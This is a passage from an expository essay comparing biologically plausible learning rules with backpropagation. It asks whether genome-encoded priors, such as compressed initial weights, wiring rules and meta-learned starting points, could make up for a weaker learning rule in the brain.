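Finally, a single alignment figure doesn't distinguish perturbation errors, which are random and average out over many trials, from the errors of random feedback, which can repeatedly push the same weight the wrong way. It can also hide a layer that hardly learns, if other layers account for most of the gradient. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) objects that studies of feedback alignment have mostly reported only task accuracy and alignment since Lillicrap and colleagues introduced the method. It proposes additional checks,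 including whether the updates keep a stable size and whether the network benefits from its depth.

### Slower learning and worse solutions

A weak rule can learn the same thing more slowly, or it can stop at a worse solution. Inoue's experiments show signs of both. Weight perturbation in the network with one hidden layer reached 90.2% after ten passes through the images. It reached about 97% with much longer training and large batches, close to backpropagation's 97.5 to 98%. An earlier experiment by Züge and colleagues, which Inoue cites, stopped at 92.3% after 50,000 weight changes, a result that could easily have been mistaken for the method's limit.

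Networks with five hidden layers did worse, reaching 73.1% accuracy after ten passes. In longer training, their accuracy collapsed with batches of 4,000 but reached about 93% with batches of 10,000. A lower learning rate or averaging over several perturbations made training more stable. The deeper networks still never matched backpropagation within the time allowed, though more training might have closed the gap.

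A rule that is merely slower than backpropagation needs some multiple of backpropagation's compute to reach the same accuracy. But if a rule stops improving at 80% on a task where backpropagation reaches 90%, it may need only modestly more compute to reach 75%, while no amount of extra training will get it to 85%. An approximate rule can have such a limit because it settles where its own weight changes average zero, even if following the exact gradient would still reduce the error. Perturbation learning largely avoids this problem because its changes follow the gradient on average when the perturbations are small.

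### Image recognition tests

Feedback alignment did well in Lillicrap and colleagues' early experiments. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) then tested it on harder images, along with target propagation. Target propagation sends each layer a target activity instead of an error, and the target comes from a second set of connections that learn to run the network backwards.

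They used the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small color pictures of ten kinds of object), and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). Most of their networks were locally connected, so each unit received input from a small patch of the image. Units with different patches didn't share weights as they do in a convolutional network, because neurons have no known way to keep their synapses identical. The researchers chose architectures that suited target propagation and searched separately for good settings for each learning method.

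Some of the approximate rules came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, all of them did very badly:

| Learning method on ImageNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, shared weights | 36.1% |
| Backpropagation, separate weights | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment, separate weights | 6.9% |
| Best version of target propagation | 1.7% |
| Target propagation with no backpropagation in any layer | 0.7% |

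Guessing would score 0.1%. Replacing backpropagation with feedback alignment lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points, while removing weight sharing lowered it by 7.5. In this test, the learning rule mattered more than weight sharing, which is one of the most useful biases that engineers build into image networks. But Bartunov and colleagues caution that years of work have adapted network designs to backpropagation, and similar effort might help the other rules.

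They also consider whether evolved priors could explain why people recognize objects so well despite results like these. A network without such priors may score poorly as much because it lacks them as because its learning rule is flawed. But they argue that people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, which suggests that the brain has a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm. The argument is reasonable but doesn't show how efficient that algorithm is. A person learning to read, for example, starts with visual and language circuits that evolution shaped, and a fairly weak rule might be enough to adapt them.

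Later methods improved the feedback connections. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) describes two ways to train feedback weights that start out random, one based on a 1994 algorithm by Kolen and Pollack. In the Kolen-Pollack method, each forward weight and its feedback counterpart receive the same change at every step, and both shrink by a small percentage. The identical changes leave the difference between them untouched, and the shrinking gradually removes it. With a shrinkage of 1% per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps. The method works without transmitting either synapse's strength to the other, but it requires both to receive the same change.

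*Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) tested this method on ResNets, a family of image networks with shortcuts between layers. The method matched backpropagation on 18-layer and 50-layer versions, but did worse on a different 50-layer design and on 101-layer and 152-layer networks. Poor training settings may explain some of this gap, because the right settings depended heavily on the architecture.

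More recent methods continue to narrow the gap. The largest comparison for product feedback alignment, a 2024 method from Al Mubasher and Awad's review, used an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. The method's two versions reached 68.46% and 69.30% accuracy, against 69.69% for backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad found no results for it on a 50-layer ResNet or a language model of GPT's size. They also list a 2025 rule modeled on dendrites (a neuron's input branches) that performs competitively with backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and a small part of ImageNet. This rule has also trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, but it has not been tested on the full ImageNet dataset.

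Some impressive results don't test an approximate rule. The same review lists a score of 85.65% on ImageNet for a network of spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, but the network's designers trained it with a form of backpropagation.

The gap of 0.4 percentage points for product feedback alignment was measured in ResNets, which share weights across the image, so the result doesn't meet Bartunov and colleagues' requirement that a theory of the cortex work without weight sharing. Even equal accuracy wouldn't imply equal training compute, which is what a compute estimate needs.

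Several biological restrictions can be harder to meet together than one at a time. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, removed implausible features from predictive coding, a method that can closely approximate backpropagation. Letting the network learn its own feedback weights, which avoids the weight transport problem, made almost no difference on MNIST or on a similar set of clothing images. When Millidge removed all the implausible features together, performance fell in every case, and some networks did little better than chance. A rule that matches backpropagation after solving only the weight transport problem may therefore still learn much less well in a brain. But all these networks began with random weights, so the results don't show how the rules would do with an inherited starting point.

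### Error signals in the cortex

The benchmarks test proposed rules, and the brain may use a better one. Whether individual neurons receive their own error signals is an important clue, because a rule that gives each neuron a roughly correct signal avoids the very large losses of perturbation learning.

In an experiment by Francioni, Tang and colleagues, mice controlled two small groups of neurons. The experiment suits this question well because the experimenters decided how each neuron affected the result, so they knew which neurons had to become more active and which less. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites as the mice learned, and that the mice failed to learn when the team inhibited those signals.

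The failure to learn suggests that learning depends partly on these signals, although inhibiting dendrites could disrupt a neuron in other ways. How much the signals help depends on their precision, which the experiment didn't establish. If they have the right sign for most neurons, alignment could be fairly high, as the earlier calculation showed, but if they have the right sign only slightly more often than chance, it would be low. The chosen neurons also controlled the display directly, which makes them more like a network's output layer than a hidden layer several steps away, where credit assignment is hardest.

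O'Reilly argues that the cortex solves the whole problem by comparing its activity at two moments. For roughly 100 milliseconds, activity reflects a prediction of what will happen next. The outcome then arrives and changes the activity. If an output neuron was less active than the outcome required, its activity rises, and feedback connections pass some of the rise down to hidden neurons. The change in a hidden neuron's activity is its error signal, so the cortex doesn't need separate neurons to carry errors. O'Reilly suggests that the two states may come from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The thalamus receives many weak inputs from higher cortical areas, which could carry the prediction. It also receives a few very strong inputs from lower areas, which fire in bursts and could carry the outcome.

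An experiment that Jang and colleagues published in 2026 fits this theory. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time, at either 25 or 50 pulses per second in each half of that period. After ten repetitions, the synapses had strengthened if the rate rose halfway through and weakened if it fell. A constant rate produced no lasting change, even at 50 pulses per second. That result contradicts the idea that synapses strengthen whenever the neurons on both sides are very active.

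The experiment supports the local part of O'Reilly's theory, since synapses responded to a change in activity over time. It didn't test whether the change that reaches a hidden neuron in a living cortex matches the gradient. That match depends on how well feedback connections correspond to forward ones, which is the weight transport problem.

O'Reilly considers backpropagation the only algorithm powerful enough to meet his requirement for a theory of the cortex. But a weaker algorithm could be enough if evolved priors supply much of what the brain would otherwise have to learn, so in setting that requirement he partly assumes that priors don't make up for a weaker learning rule.

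Other models also suggest that living circuits could come close to backpropagation. In Benna's (2026) model, the same populations of neurons carry both predictions and errors. It performed about as well as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and learned in a similar number of passes through the data. If the cortex works like this, there may be little deficit for evolved priors to make up. Even an alignment of 0.7 would only double the number of steps.

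Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer backpropagation and co-wrote Bartunov and colleagues' paper, has suggested since 2023 that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He argues that large language models have far fewer connections than a brain yet contain much more knowledge than any one person has.

Hinton's comparison is about how much knowledge a learner can store in each connection, and the models learn from far more text than anyone could read. A child, by contrast, has plenty of synapses but little experience, and has to learn as much as possible from each example. Backpropagation could be better at packing knowledge into a limited number of weights without being better at learning from a few examples, so the comparison gives no estimate of how many extra steps the brain's rule would need.

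## How much innate ability fits in the genome

Anything evolution contributes to a child's learning must be inherited, almost entirely through DNA. DNA has a known capacity, which limits how detailed an inherited prior can be.

### The information budget

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome carries at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. Zador compares this to about an hour of streaming video. Cotra's genome anchor uses the number of bytes as its number of parameters.

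The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Specifying which of about 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A list of 10¹⁴ synapses therefore needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. For 10¹⁵ synapses, the ratio is about 6 million. Neither figure includes the strengths of the synapses.

Only part of the genome's capacity is available for innate ability, because the same DNA has to build the rest of the body and some of it probably does nothing useful. If a tenth of the capacity went to the brain, that would be 75 megabytes.

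Some animals' genomes have room for a complete list of the connections between their neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that such a list would take at most 9 × 10⁴ bits. The worm's genome holds 2 × 10⁸ bits. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has more than 10 billion times as many synapses.

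The genome's rules for growing connections can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. Other rules connect cells whose surface molecules match, or copy one circuit many times. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction fits in one sentence and determines how an expert network should play, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation. A small genome can specify a great deal if the brain does the remaining computation during its lifetime, and lifetime compute already includes that computation.

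If evolution pretrained the brain, it can't have passed on anything like as many separately chosen weights as GPT-3 has. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 500 times the capacity of the genome. Evolution could only have passed on a compressed version of the brain's weights, or rules from which useful weights grow.

The human genome could have been bigger. Zador points out that it is about average for a mammal, and that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large. The lungfish is weak evidence that our genome could have held much more information, though, since a long genome can consist largely of repeated sequences that carry little information. Zador also suggests that the limit on genome size may even be useful, because a short set of rules has to capture general patterns instead of details.

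### How a few inherited bits can save a lot of learning

The number of bits in a prior is a poor guide to how much learning it saves. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presents a simple model in which a few bits save a great deal. An organism has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations works, and the rest are equally useless, so the organism can't tell when it is close. Each gene either fixes one connection, rightly or wrongly, or leaves it open. The organism guesses the open connections at random, up to 1,000 times in its life, and has more offspring if it finds the working combination early.

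With all 20 connections open, finding the answer would take about a million guesses on average. Each correct inherited setting halves that number, so ten bits of genome reduce it to 1,024 and make learning about a thousand times faster. A wrong inherited setting makes success impossible.

Hinton and Nowlan also found that organisms that learn evolve much faster than organisms that don't, even though nothing an individual learns enters its genes. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, but a learning organism with 19 correct settings and one open connection finds the answer in about two guesses. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as learning giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

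The model also gives a reason why evolution might leave some connections to learning. Genetically fixing one connection correctly saves about 500 guesses when ten are left to learning, but only one guess when it is the last. The selection pressure to replace learning with inheritance therefore weakens as learning becomes easy, so an animal that learns well may inherit less than its genome has room for.

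These savings are so large because the organism has nothing to guide its search. If the score were instead the number of correct connections, a learner could change one connection at a time and keep each change that raised the score, which would take about 20 trials. A learner that received a separate error for every connection, as backpropagation provides, could correct all 20 after one trial.

| Learner | Trials with nothing inherited | Trials with ten correct settings inherited | Saving |
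|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly, with an all-or-nothing score | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,024-fold |
| Changes one connection at a time, with a graded score | 20 | 10 | 2-fold |
| Receives a separate error for each connection | 1 | 1 | None |

With a graded score, the inherited settings halve the weaker learner's work and don't help the stronger one. This narrows the gap between them, which is compensation on a very small scale. The same thing could happen in a large circuit trained by weight perturbation, which is slower than backpropagation by a factor of roughly the number of weights it adjusts. If inherited wiring left 1,000 weights to adjust instead of a million, weight perturbation would be about 1,000 times slower than backpropagation instead of about a million times slower.

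Backpropagation loses its advantage over guessing when the score is all-or-nothing, because the gradient is then zero almost everywhere. Inherited settings help both methods in that case. A prior is therefore most valuable to a backpropagation-trained network for things that are hard to learn from experience, such as avoiding a predator that kills an animal at the animal's first mistake.

Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection in their model its own gene for simplicity, and they say their argument doesn't depend on this. In a real brain, one gene affects a vast number of connections. A mutation that reproduced one useful learned association would probably disturb thousands of others, which makes it harder for evolution to make specific learned associations innate.

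The genome's capacity therefore gives no useful upper bound on the compute that priors could save. 6 × 10⁹ bits could in principle reduce compute by a factor of 2 to the power of six billion compared with blind guessing, but they might save very little compared with a learner that has a good gradient.

### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues measured how much ability fits into a compact set of wiring rules. Their genomic bottleneck algorithm uses a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain:

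1. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. For a neuron that receives one pixel of an image, the label gives the pixel's row and column.
2. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it for every pair of neurons produces all the weights of the large network.
3. The large network trains on its task by backpropagation for a short time. For handwritten digits, this takes 10,000 images.
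4. The small network trains to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it can.
5. The small network's version of the weights becomes the large network's next starting point, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

The error on the task never reaches the small network, which only learns to copy weights. This makes the fourth step unrealistic, because what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the overall effect is similar to that of natural selection.

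The small network can stay small because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. Despite its size, it held a surprising amount of ability. The table shows the large network's accuracy before any training of its own, on tasks where guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
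| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color pictures (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Color pictures (CIFAR-10) | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The method also worked for networks that learn from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, the large network played very well from the start even when compressed about 3,500-fold. A simulated running cheetah ran almost as well from the start as it ever would when its network was compressed 4.9-fold, but that network had only about 6,000 parameters before compression.

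All these ratios are far below the 600,000-fold gap between the genome and a list of the brain's synapses. But larger networks may compress better, and absolute sizes are more relevant to what a genome can hold. The small network that scored 76% on color pictures has about 15,000 parameters. At four bytes each, they take up 60 kilobytes, and the human genome could hold more than 12,000 such sets. So there seems to be plenty of room for specific innate skills, although the genome has to encode them in a much less convenient form than network weights.

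The compressed starting point raised the network's initial score on the color pictures but didn't make it learn faster. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted the learning curves sideways to line up their starting scores, the compressed networks' curves matched the ordinary network's. A network that started at 76% improved from there just as an ordinary network did after training to 76%. If human priors worked like this, an artificial network without them would need only a fixed amount of extra training to catch up.

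In a control experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers shuffled the weights that the small network produced. This destroyed the innate skill, and accuracy fell to chance, but the network given the shuffled weights still learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. The overall spread of weight values was evidently useful regardless of their positions.

### Transfer to new tasks

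Inherited initial weights are more valuable if they also help with tasks that evolution never encountered. The results on this were mixed. A network whose initial weights were compressed from one trained on handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

Initial weights compressed from a network trained on the color pictures did much better on photographs of house numbers. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through the house-number images. Starting from the picture network's full weights reduced this to one pass, and starting from the compressed version, with 92 times fewer parameters, worked just as well. A prior small enough to fit through a bottleneck thus cut the number of passes a network trained by backpropagation needed by a factor of about 20, though only on a task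 closely related to the original one.

The benefit depended on which layers carried over. When only the first layer did, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes from the compressed start and 4.8 from the uncompressed one. Compression therefore seems to have kept the general features and dropped some of the unhelpful detail. When only the last two layers carried over, the network learned more slowly than from random weights, probably because these layers were too specialized to the original pictures.

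Compression helped the simulated cheetah in a similar way. Without it, the cheetah often learned odd ways to move forward, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. The compressed networks learned only to run normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner.

All of these networks used backpropagation for lifetime learning, so results from them can show how much a prior helps a learner with an exact gradient, but not whether it would help more if the learning rule were approximate.

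### Wiring rules based on genes and position

*Complex computation from developmental priors* describes rules that are closer to biology. Each neuron expresses certain genes to certain degrees, and a second table specifies how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. The weights of a layer are

W = X O Yᵀ

where X lists the gene expression of the sending neurons, Y that of the receiving neurons, and O holds the interactions between genes. If a sender expresses only gene 1, at strength 2, a receiver expresses only gene 2, at strength 1, and the interaction between the two genes is 0.5, the weight between the neurons is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. Here the error on the task does pass back through the weights to the genes, so training improves the rules directly.

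This basic version saved few parameters. To match the 93% accuracy of ordinary training, a one-layer network for handwritten digits needed nine genes, which took 90% as many parameters as the network had weights. A second version placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene active in a round patch, with its strength fading from the center. Each patch takes only three numbers to describe, however many neurons it covers. With this change, 10% of the parameters were enough for the same network. A network with a hidden layer scored above 80% with 4,000-fold compression, about four times what Shuvaev's method achieved at a similar score.

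Some of this success is due more to the handwritten-digit task than to development. For the network with a hidden layer, a mathematical compression that used random patterns and no biology did about as well as the gene rules. On the harder color pictures, the gene rules compressed the network only sevenfold and scored 52.5%, compared with 50.6% for a standard network with the same number of parameters.

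The rules could also encode an ability to learn quickly. In one test, a network saw a single example of each of five unfamiliar written characters, changed its weights twice, and then had to recognize new examples. The outer loop selected starting weights by how well the network did after those two changes. Accuracy was 89.5% without compression, 90.5% with 10-fold compression, 86.1% with 500-fold and 83.2% with 1,000-fold. Guessing would score 20%. A compact genome can therefore preserve most of an ability to learn quickly if the outer loop selects for that ability, as Grimmer expects natural selection to do. Shuvaev's outer loop didn't select for it, which may be why its networks got only a head start.

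An earlier version of *Complex computation from developmental priors* tested transfer by freezing the first layer of a network trained on images of clothing and retraining the rest on digits. A standard network scored below 70%, while networks grown from the spatial rules scored 80 to 90%. Networks grown from spatial rules that had never been trained on clothing also beat the standard network, but by less, so part of the advantage came from neighboring neurons having similar connections, which suits images of any kind.

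These savings in parameters don't by themselves save compute, because the computer still has to run the full network on every image. A network with a hidden layer took 97 seconds to train through the gene rules and 89 seconds to train directly. A compact description saves compute only if it lets the network learn from fewer examples or in fewer steps.

### How little training a visual system needs

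In *Wiring Up Vision*, Geiger, Schrimpf and colleagues tested how many training steps a network can save by starting with better weights. They began with a trained image network whose internal activity resembles that of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognize objects. They compressed its weights into simple statistical distributions, then drew a new network's starting weights from those distributions. Before any training, the new network matched the brain 54% as well as the fully trained network did. Briefly training about 5% of its synapses raised this to about 80%, with roughly one hundredth as many synapse changes as full training.

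The inherited distribution accounts for only part of that hundredfold saving. Geiger and colleagues also found that ordinary training reaches about 80% of the match after only 2% of the usual changes, so most of the benefit of training comes early, with or without a good start. Matching the brain's activity is also a different goal from recognizing objects accurately, and the last few points of accuracy may take most of the training. Finally, the starting distribution came from a network already trained on labeled photographs, so the saving applies to a learner that inherits the result, as a child does.

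### Reusing one module

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied memory instead of vision. Their networks read a string of binary digits and had to report, for example, whether the last *n* digits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned this for *n* = 2, then added a copy of its existing module for each longer stretch. A reservoir is a recurrent network, meaning its activity feeds back into itself, whose internal connections are fixed and only the output is trained. Here the connections inside each copy stayed fixed, but those between modules had to change.

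Backpropagation trained the connections between modules directly in one version, and trained a small network that generated them in the other. The number of parameters in the direct version grew with the number of modules and the square of module size, while the small network hardly grew as modules were added. The generated connections were much more repetitive, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90 between the patterns of connections into different modules, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 in the direct version. In networks with small modules, the generated connections were also more robust to random disturbance.

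Repeating one circuit therefore builds a larger memory with few extra parameters, and a genome may build a larger cortex the same way. But Hamidi and colleagues measure efficiency as task difficulty divided by the number of parameters, which leaves out compute. Some of the small networks also took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights. And the tasks suit repetition unusually well, since remembering each additional digit takes much the same operation.

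### Is the cortex born knowing anything?

The experiments show that a genome could hold useful skills, but they don't show how much of human ability it holds. Zador argues that most animal behavior is innate. His best example is deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He also cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, and rats that avoid the smell of fox urine without learning to.

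Zador's evolutionary argument compares two species that perform equally well as adults. One is born with 98% of its adult ability, while the other is born with 50% and learns the rest in a month. More of the first species survive that month, so it outcompetes the second. Zador assumes here that learning doesn't make better adults, but he grants that it can when the environment changes. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

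The learning-from-scratch hypothesis leaves much less room for inherited skills. On this view, the cortex, the striatum (a region beneath it) and the cerebellum initially produce useless output and become useful only through learning. Together, they make up about 90% of the brain's volume. The brainstem and hypothalamus, by contrast, work from birth. The cortex's learning algorithm, its large-scale wiring and the signals that train it can all still be innate, so the hypothesis doesn't make the cortex a blank slate.

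Evidence from newborns and from the structure of the cortex suggests that the cortex starts with little innate knowledge. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that regions below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do, and Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex takes control of the eyes, face, head and limbs only gradually, over the first year and beyond. The cortex also looks broadly similar throughout, although different parts handle vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm with different inputs could explain this, but it is hard to see how nearly identical circuits could contain such different knowledge from the start.

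Granule cells, which are very small, numerous neurons especially common in the cerebellum, seem to combine incoming signals in patterns that are partly random in each individual. If so, genes can't specify in advance what a particular combination will mean, and the neurons that receive it have to learn. This design could also help a brain with a weak learning rule, because a wide layer of random combinations will contain some useful ones, and a single trainable layer can pick them out without sending errors any further back. Evolution would then have made credit assignment easier through wiring, without supplying any knowledge.

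Some evidence also suggests that the cortex does not start entirely from scratch. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites experiments on ferrets in which neurons in the visual cortex responded to edges at particular angles before the animals opened their eyes, even when the experimenters had silenced the spontaneous activity that might have trained them. Wiring and learning also overlap during development, so there may be no clear moment at which to measure what the cortex can do before it learns.

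Much of Zador's evidence is compatible with either position. A mouse that flees from a looming shape uses a circuit in the brainstem, so its behavior doesn't show that the cortex inherited anything. A behavior can also be both innate and learned. A bird might be born able to recognize good song but not to sing it, and then practice until it recognizes its own song as good. The positions differ over how much specific knowledge the cortex inherits. The evidence so far suggests that it inherits some simple features and a great deal of structure.

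The two positions also imply different sizes for evolved priors. If evolution supplied a lot of specific knowledge, that knowledge would take up more of the genome but might save only a fixed amount of compute, as in the compressed networks that got a head start but learned no faster. If the cortex instead learns nearly everything from scratch, evolution mainly contributed a good design, including innate reward circuits. A design needs few bits and could speed up learning throughout life, so it could save more compute than inherited knowledge.

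## Testing whether innate wiring rescues weak learning rules

An innate start can make up for a weak learning rule only if it helps that rule more than it helps backpropagation. An innate start here means anything useful in place before learning begins, such as evolved weights or wiring. An experiment can test this by training networks with backpropagation and with an approximate rule, each from both a random start and an innate one.

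### Two rules and two starts

The figures in this table are invented. They are the numbers of training steps that each network needs to reach the same accuracy.

| | Random start | Innate start |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 100 | 50 |
| Approximate rule | 1,000 | 60 |
| Gap between the rules | 10-fold | 1.2-fold |

The innate start makes backpropagation twice as fast and the approximate rule about 17 times as fast. This narrows the gap between them from 10-fold to 1.2-fold, so the innate start compensates for the weaker rule. If the approximate rule needed 500 steps from the innate start instead of 60, the start would speed up both rules equally and the gap would still be 10-fold.

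We need all four figures to tell whether the innate start makes up for the weaker rule. The approximate rule's drop from 1,000 with a random start to 60 with an innate one shows that the innate start helps it, but backpropagation might have gained just as much. The two rules are close from an innate start, at 60 for the approximate rule and 50 for backpropagation, but they might have been close from a random start too.

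The comparison should also use the ratio of training steps rather than the difference. Suppose the approximate rule needs 1,000 steps without the innate start and 500 with it, while backpropagation needs 100 and 50. The gap shrinks from 900 steps to 450, which looks like compensation, but the approximate rule still needs ten times as many steps as backpropagation. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training can also be misleading. On an easy task, both rules may reach 99% from a good start, and the gap disappears only because neither can go much higher.

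It is fairer to run the outer loop separately for each learning rule than to give both rules the same innate start, and to find the best step size for each of the four combinations of rule and start. Evolution shaped each brain around the rule that brain uses, and a start that suits one rule may suit another badly. Giving backpropagation a start designed for the other rule would exaggerate how much innate wiring compensates for a weaker rule.

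Innate wiring would fully compensate for using feedback alignment instead of backpropagation if it supplied hidden layers good enough to leave unchanged. The two rules make the same changes to the output weights and differ only in how they change the hidden layers, so they become identical when only the output weights are trained. The gap can return when a new task requires changes to the hidden layers, so experiments are most informative when they train those layers too.

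### Starting weights made for a local rule

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2020), in *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity*, searched for starting weights that let a simple local rule train hidden layers. Their networks learn from each example in three steps:

1. The input passes forward through the network and produces an output.
2. The correct answer, or the error, travels along direct feedback connections to the hidden layers and shifts their activity.
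3. Each synapse that can learn changes by α(ab − b²w), where a is the activity of the sending neuron, b is the shifted activity of the receiving neuron, w is the synapse's current strength and α is its learning rate.

The formula in the third step is Oja's rule. The ab term strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and the b²w term stops the weights from growing forever. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, a synapse strengthens until w reaches 2. The rule has no error term, so whether the changes are useful depends on how the feedback shifts the hidden neurons' activity.

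The outer loop set the starting weights, the feedback weights, each synapse's learning rate and the strength of the feedback in each layer. To set them, it simulated a lifetime of learning, tested the network at the end, and backpropagated the error through the entire lifetime. It repeated this for 20,000 lifetimes on one kind of task and 40,000 on another.

For comparison, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar gave the same architecture its own outer loop but let it learn by gradient descent during its lifetime, so both learning rules had an innate start. In the image tasks, a network saw five examples of each of five unfamiliar classes, one image at a time, and then classified new examples. Guessing would give an error of 80%.

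| Task | Error when only the output layer learns | Error with the local rule | Error with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 4.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Handwritten characters, one class after another | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Photographs | 48.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The local rule matched gradient descent when examples from different classes were mixed together, and did slightly better when the classes arrived one after another. Its advantage was much larger when a network had to learn ten curves in sequence and remember them all. With three layers learning in each network, the local rule's error was about a tenth of gradient descent's. Under the local rule, learning a new curve interfered far less with what the network had learned about earlier ones.

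A weak rule can therefore match gradient-based learning when the initial wiring suits it. But in the image tasks, the inherited layers accounted for most of the performance, as the first column of the table shows. On the characters, learning in a hidden layer removed only about a third of the remaining errors. That was also the only hidden layer that learned, and it was directly below the output, where credit assignment is easiest. The result is therefore weak evidence about a brain that has to adjust many layers at once.

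The local rule's weight changes were often only weakly aligned with the gradient, and in some layers they pointed against it. The earlier calculation, in which progress depends on the square of the alignment, implies that such a rule should barely work. But that calculation assumes that each step should lower the current error as much as possible. Here, the outer loop had selected the starting point and the feedback so that the whole series of changes would end well, even if individual steps pointed the wrong way. If evolution selected the brain's starting point in a similar way, low alignment would not prove that the brain learns slowly.

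Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also prove that a sufficiently wide and deep network of this kind can imitate any learning algorithm, given the right starting and feedback weights. So in principle, there is no limit to how far good initial wiring can compensate for a simple learning rule. They concede that such proofs have little bearing on how well a method works in practice.

The researchers also found that the networks that learned best started with less useful hidden layers. To see whether a network could have both advantages, they took starting weights that worked well when only the output layer learned, froze them, and let the outer loop add feedback and learning to earlier layers. The network didn't improve. Evolution may involve a similar tradeoff between a brain that works well at birth and one that a local rule can easily improve, although results from a few small networks can't establish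 that.

The experiment has no randomly initialized networks for comparison, so it can't show how far the gap shrank. It also gives each synapse its own inherited starting strength and learning rate, which is far more detail than a genome could specify for a human brain. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar suggest that a future outer loop should choose general patterns of connection instead.

Their control shows that the comparison with backpropagation depends heavily on tuning. The gradient-based method they started from had an error of 0.072 when examples from the ten curves arrived in mixed order, about 140 times the local rule's error of 0.00051. After they tuned it as carefully as their own method, its error fell to 0.00057, about the same as the local rule's.

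### A single broadcast signal

The feedback in Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's networks gives each hidden neuron its own signal. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, tried something weaker, a single number m that reaches every synapse that can learn. After each trial, the learned part P of a layer's weights becomes

λP + ηm·hᵢhᵢ₋₁ᵀ

where hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ are the activities of the sending and receiving layers, η is a learning rate, and λ makes old changes fade. A small control network calculates m from the activity of the last hidden layer and from whether the answer was right. The outer loop sets all the fixed weights, including those of the control network, by gradient descent.

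One task was to infer a ranking. In each lifetime, the network received eight new items with an unknown ranking and learned only from the seven neighboring pairs, such as A above B and B above C. Learning was then switched off, and the network had to rank the other 21 pairs, such as A and C, which it had never seen together.

Levine and colleagues report that their networks did better than popular learning models on this and related tasks. Similar networks without the outer loop, the local rule or the control network did worse. The broadcast signal's success here is notable because such signals usually train random networks slowly.

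But every lifetime in the outer loop involved a ranking, so the network inherited the assumption that items have a linear order. A learner without that assumption has no reason to infer that A comes above C. The comparison tests whether innate wiring compensates for a weak learning rule only if the gradient-trained learner also had an outer loop on rankings. Otherwise, it mostly measures the benefit of knowing the kind of problem in advance.

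### Starts simple enough to inherit

A genome could easily set the typical size of the starting weights. In *The Influence of Initial Connectivity on Biologically Plausible Learning*, Liu, Zhang and Liu (2024) varied this size in recurrent networks and trained them with either backpropagation or e-prop. E-prop is an approximate rule that keeps only the parts of the gradient a synapse could measure locally.

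The size matters because activity passes through the same connections repeatedly. In a loop that halves its activity each round, a signal falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after ten rounds. If the loop multiplies its activity by 1.5 instead, the signal grows about 58-fold over the same ten rounds. A factor near 1 lets the network keep a signal long enough to connect an error with an earlier cause. The Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the average factor, so its best value is close to 0.

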